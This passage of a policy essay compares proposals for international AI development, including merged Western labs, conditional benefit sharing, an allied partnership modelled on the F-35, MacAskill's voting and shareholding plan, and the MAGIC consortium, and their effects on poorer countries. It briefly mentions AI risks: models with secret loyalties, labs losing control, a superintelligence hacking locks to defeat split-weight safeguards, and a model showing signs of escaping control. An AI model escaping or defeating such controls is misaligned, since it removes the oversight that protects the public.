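| Allied democracies | Mostly Washington, though allies might be able to block major decisions | Allies have money, chips and engineers; others have little except restraint | Early access and profits for allies, limited access and small payments for others | Washington ignores the rules after it has won, or China races |
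| Worldwide body | Member states, under rules that nobody has agreed | Their consent to a ban on rival projects | Medicines and other inventions, shared among members | Governments never agree, or one of them cheats |

### Several Western labs or one

People abroad now have bargaining power with the labs mainly as customers. If OpenAI doubled its prices in Kenya, a company in Nairobi could switch to Claude or Gemini. It would lose that option if the Western labs merged, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition gives companies a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and that a single project wouldn't naturally have one.

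The project could let many companies adapt its model and compete to sell it. The Nairobi company could then choose between ten sellers, but officials could withdraw the model from all ten with one decision. Competing labs give only partial protection against this, because Washington can send the same export order to every American lab. But the labs would have a reason to object, because they could lose revenue.

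People who want a merger worry that competing labs rush, since a lab that spends three months checking a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Forethought accepts this but thinks a merger might reduce the rush only modestly. Regulators could limit it without a merger by holding every lab to the same safety rules, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. Rival labs also look for faults in each other's models, and they publish safety research partly to appear more responsible.

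A merger would leave spies with fewer targets. If each of three labs independently had a 20% chance of losing its model weights to spies in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 49% (1 − 0.8³). A merged project would be safer if its chance of theft were below that, which seems likely if intelligence agencies protected it. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and the agencies could protect three separate labs instead.

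The same arithmetic applies to the risk that a lab loses control of its AI, except that the labs use similar methods, so a flaw in one lab's model may well exist in the others. If so, the labs' chances of losing control aren't independent, and merging the labs removes much less of the risk.

The effect on the race with China is also unclear. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. And if the American government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would find it politically harder to stop when a warning sign appeared.

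Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. While several labs exist, their engineers have the skill to notice if a rival has given its model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. A single project would have fewer qualified critics. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president with limited time can supervise one project more easily than three. Congress could write rules to prevent abuses, but a project with the only superintelligence might be able to ignore them.

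Forethought is very uncertain about the effects of a merger, but its best guess is that one would do more harm than good. The case against merging seems even stronger for people abroad. They would lose their choice of supplier and, unlike Americans, could not vote for the president who oversaw the project. They might still prefer a merger if competition made a global disaster much more likely, because waiting two years for a safe model is better than dying in a catastrophe.

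### Benefits in return for restraint

A national project would still have one selfish reason to share, which is to persuade other countries not to build superintelligence themselves. The leading state could promise them benefits if they hold back, an arrangement usually called conditional or strategic benefit sharing.

In their report on benefit sharing, Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for it. The first two are to help poorer countries grow faster and to give them enough technical capacity to make their own choices about AI. The third is geopolitical, and includes winning allies, getting other countries to accept safety standards, and giving rivals less reason to race. A government can have all three motives, but they would lead it to share with different countries. It would start with Nigeria if it mainly wanted to reduce poverty, but with China if its main aim were strategic,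 because China is the country most able to build a rival system.

The leading state would have a lot to offer besides money:

- **Access to AI.** It could share models a generation or two behind its best, or specialised models for medicine or farming. It could also monitor how people use them and cut off anyone who misuses them.
- **Technical resources.** Dennis and colleagues suggest shared pools of computing capacity, subsidised use of data centres, training for engineers, and public collections of data.
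- **Security.** It could promise military protection, or share systems that detect new diseases and stop cyberattacks.
- **A voice.** Other countries could help decide how to test models and when to release them.
- **Promises not to act.** It could agree not to use its AI to spy on other governments or overthrow them.

The leading state can end online access at any time, which makes it safer to give than weights but harder to rely on.

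Countries sometimes share technology with rivals when both would suffer from an accident. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China data on satellite positions to prevent collisions. Sharing AI is harder because the same model can be used to prevent a cyberattack or to plan one. Some economic models of AI races also suggest that giving technology to a country that is behind can make a race more likely by improving that country's chance of winning. Giving it money or medicines would have less of this effect.

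#### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's offers

Aschenbrenner proposes two groups of countries. The inner group, a close alliance of democracies, would build superintelligence. Members of the outer group, which could include dictatorships, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dangerous uses of AI. He compares this to the bargain behind Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer comes with a threat, since Situational Awareness also calls for American leadership to enforce the ban on other superintelligence projects "if necessary".

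Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting this offer than continuing to compete.

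The Chinese Communist Party would probably find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept, because it would have to give up a weapon but wouldn't have to help spread a political system that threatens its rule. Amodei's terms better suit countries that aren't rivals, such as Brazil or Indonesia, which might support the coalition in return for cheap access.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion* ("entente" is Amodei's word for the coalition), calls this whole strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical views. He argues mainly that nobody knows how to control AGI. If he is right, the quality of the offer hardly matters, because the winner of the race would probably lose control of AGI before it had any benefits to share.

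#### Who has something to trade

Even if the strategy worked, it would reward countries for the trouble they could cause. China could demand a great deal for giving up its AI projects, but Nigeria has no such project and so has almost nothing to give up. A middle-sized country might even start an AI programme to be rewarded for stopping it.

Poorer countries have a few things to bargain with. They could refuse to host data centres for companies trying to escape the rules. They could also withhold new data, such as medical records or recordings of African languages, though the labs have already trained on most of what is public.

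The conditions themselves could do harm. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier might forbid a recipient to develop competing models or use any other company's data centres. A country that accepted could become more dependent on the supplier than it was before.

Access also wouldn't reach many of the people who need help most. In 2023, 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet. One study of the region found that 47% of people in cities used it, but only 12% in the countryside. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend paying for cables, mobile networks and electricity now, which also means nobody has to trust a promise about what will happen after superintelligence.

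### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

Suppose that the United States offers China a tenth of all the wealth that superintelligence produces if China stops trying to build it. Both countries might prefer this to a dangerous race. China could still have good reason to refuse:

1. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States needs China's restraint, so it has a reason to promise a lot.
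2. China stops. Its researchers leave for other jobs and its chips become obsolete, so it can't easily start again.
3. The United States builds superintelligence and no longer needs anything from China. Keeping the promise now costs it a tenth of an enormous fortune.
4. No international court can make it pay. Countries normally keep such promises because they want others to trust them next time, or because they fear retaliation, but a country with superintelligence might need no partners and fear nobody.
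5. Chinese officials can foresee all this, so they refuse at the start.

Even if American officials are sincere, a later president or Congress could break their promise. Roosevelt promised Britain full atomic cooperation after the war, but Congress, unaware of the promise, ended that cooperation within two years of his death.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much China would need to trust the United States to accept a deal. Suppose continuing to race is worth 3 to China, a deal the United States honours is worth 6, and a deal it breaks is worth 0. If p is the probability that the United States keeps its word, the deal is worth 6p, so China should accept only if p is above one half. If the United States delivers a third of the benefits in advance, the deal is worth 2 + 4p, and China should accept if p is above one quarter.

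Payments in advance therefore help, but the most valuable benefits, such as cures that superintelligence has yet to discover, can't be handed over in advance. China could also take the payment and carry on developing AI in secret, and any chips included in the payment would help it do so. The two countries could limit their losses by moving in small steps, with inspections after each one. China might pause its largest training runs but keep its researchers together, so that it could restart if the payments stopped. This works only if China could still catch up after restarting, which it might not be able to do if the leading country's AI was rapidly improving itself.

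The United States could also give other countries shares in the lab before it succeeds, so that they wouldn't depend on a president's goodwill for money. But the lab and its data centres would still be in America, so Congress could tax the shares away even if the certificates were kept in Zurich. Senator Sanders's plan would tax away half of every existing stake.

Putting data centres in allied countries would give the hosts leverage that is harder to take back. If half the project's machines were in Canada and Japan, Washington would need Canadian and Japanese cooperation to use them. But the American government could still use the machines in the United States and build more. A host would also need the model's weights to run the superintelligence itself.

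MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights and divide them among several countries. Cryptographers already know how to split a key into nine pieces so that any six can unlock a file but five cannot. If the United States and eight other countries each held one piece, the United States could not run the model without the agreement of at least five others.

Someone who controls the building that houses the chips might still copy split weights while the model is running, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Special hardware could make this harder. But the engineers would still know how they trained the model, and a country with enough chips could train another. MacAskill proposes split weights only if they prove technically feasible.

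A superintelligence that could hack the locks or design its own chip factories might defeat all of these safeguards. Countries that want a share would therefore do better to ask early, and to ask for things they could keep if the deal collapsed. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken promise can be worse than no promise, because a country that has planned its hospitals around somebody else's AI may have neglected the alternatives.

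### A project led by the United States and its allies

Allies could also protect themselves by joining the project instead of waiting for it to share. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. Members could include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. They would jointly pay for a very large data centre and train a frontier model in it. If that went well, they would build a bigger one and eventually bring in the remaining private projects, partly by giving the partnership priority access to the newest chips.

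Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a hostile race, keeping the peace, and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. One of his better arguments is that a president who wanted to use AI against China without warning would find it hard to hide the plan from eight allies and several companies, so China would have less reason to strike first.

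However, the allies would get very little formal power. Belfield considers equal votes, unanimous decisions and votes based on contributions, but thinks the United States would fear deadlock or being outvoted. He expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting the allies, who could complain or leave. Either their citizens could send requests to the project's computers in the United States, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive a copy of the weights under strict supervision. A British hospital's access would be much more secure with a copy in Britain, because Washington couldn't cut it off by closing an account.

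The model for this is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and a group of allies. Partners that paid more got more of the technology and the work. But a junior partner's position can be weak. Turkey helped pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, but the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and didn't deliver the aircraft it had ordered.

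The allies' main leverage would be the threat to build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology. Belfield doubts they could build one, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

#### MacAskill's plan and its voting rules

MacAskill wants to give allies real votes, as Intelsat did. The United States and other countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. This is an encouraging precedent for a partnership that becomes more equal over time. But the United States had a practical reason to share satellites, since an international call needs a ground station at each end, while an AI model can work without a foreign partner.

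The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence closely, and the other four are important to chip production. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes most of the best chips, because including it would make China less likely to join. China, Taiwan and any other country could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules.

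Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Shares would be divided as follows:

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
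| New members and private investors, who would have to buy their shares | 23% |
| All countries "in good standing", free of charge | 10% |

The United States could make most decisions alone, because these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one.

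The requirement for the founders' agreement protects the allies more than the two-thirds vote does. Private investors would own shares but have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the other 77%, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, enough to win the vote on a major decision without any other country. The draft treaty that MacAskill attaches to his plan mentions only the two-thirds vote, so if governments signed it as written, the allies could lack their main protection.

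The plan would also split the weights and give the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States, a "kill switch". If two-thirds of the founders can unlock the weights, six allies could do so without the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. If any founder's leader can use the kill switch alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project. Bostrom's off switch avoids this by requiring many countries to act together, but it gives each of them less protection.

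MacAskill thinks the United States would have reason to agree to this plan because it would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips, and would still control most decisions. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets. He admits such threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is close and that whoever lacks it could lose everything. Events in 2026 don't yet show that change. The US government negotiated with Anthropic by itself in June, and its new Super Intelligence Force has no known foreign members. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes the plan, describes most of the work as unfinished and says there are no current plans to continue it.

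### A worldwide consortium

The most ambitious proposal would let every country join. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban everyone else from training models above a certain size, and would deny chips to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and its most sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet.

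MAGIC would begin with specialised systems for problems like curing cancer, and share the results with its members. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so a cure could go to Nigeria and Germany at the same time. The laboratory would move on to more general systems only if it could show they were safe, and would otherwise pause. In a later paper, *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) adds an emergency system, tested in regular drills, that could halt training anywhere and withdraw dangerous models from use.

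Poorer countries would gain more formal standing from this plan than from any other arrangement. They would be members, and their signatures would have some value because the ban would work better with each country that joined. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and no formula for dividing the profits. They also expect that security concerns might force the laboratory to limit who can do its most advanced research. Nigeria, for example, could sign the treaty and enforce the ban at home, but have no scientists at the laboratory and no influence over what the laboratory built.

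The ban could also take away something people abroad already have. Both papers suggest a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A strict ban at the lower level would stop companies from training successors to the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, so a Kenyan teacher would have to wait for MAGIC to decide that something similar was safe. Someone who takes the risk of human extinction as seriously as Miotti does would consider this a small loss.

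Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries start by imposing national bans and then build a treaty on them. They cite as precedents the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and the TRIPS agreement on patents, which they say let poorer countries produce life-saving medicines.

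Neither is very reassuring. Manufacturers soon had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no army thought those chemicals would decide a war. TRIPS allows exceptions for public health, but it also ended the Indian patent rules under which Cipla had made its cheap HIV drugs.

### Slowness, spies and vetoes

Shared projects would probably be slow. Members would argue over contracts, sites and jobs, and the jointly developed F-35 became notorious for delays and rising costs. One of MacAskill's main worries is that bureaucracy could let a rival get ahead or lead to careless mistakes with a dangerous system. He proposes letting the United States decide everyday matters alone. Slowness would be useful if the project had no serious rival, because researchers would have more time to check each model, but it would be much more dangerous if China stayed outside and kept developing its own systems.

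More members would also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb, came to the Manhattan Project as a British scientist. Belfield replies that the United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that American agencies could run the project's security. Several of the other atomic spies were American, so excluding foreigners wouldn't have kept the secret. But Belfield's reply applies only to close allies. He would exclude China himself because he thinks the risk of theft is too high, and a worldwide body would have to take that risk or keep Chinese scientists away from its best models.

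Vetoes cause the most difficult conflict, because allies who can block an American abuse of power can also block an urgent decision. If a model showed signs of escaping control, four founders who disliked the cost of a shutdown could delay it for weeks. The members could reduce this problem by letting a small group of countries pause the machines but requiring six founders to approve a restart. Washington might still fear that an ally would use a pause to bargain over something else, such as tariffs.

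### Countries outside the founding group

None of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. He accepts that this is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a small group may be the only way to get any international control. To compensate, countries that don't train large models without permission and don't attack members would get cheap access to some models, a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% of shares set aside for them. This is more generous than other forms of conditional sharing, because a country like Nigeria would be rewarded for its restraint even though it couldn't have built a rival.

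Countries would share half of the 10% equally and the other half according to population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, each country would get roughly $263 million from the equal half and about $6.10 per inhabitant from the other. Nigeria would get about $1.7 billion in total, or $7 per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get around $26,000 per person. The United States would receive $520 billion for its 52%, or about $1,500 per person, though it would also have paid for most of the project.

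Dividing the whole 10% by population would raise the Nigerian figure to about $12. Splitting it among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would give each person $125, which could make a real difference to a family living on less than $3 a day. But the money would go to governments, and the plan doesn't require them to pass it on.

Voting members would also decide which countries were in good standing. A government that quarrelled with the founders could lose its payments and all trade in AI, and would have little or no voting power over the decision. Belfield leaves it to further research to work out what poorer countries could demand.
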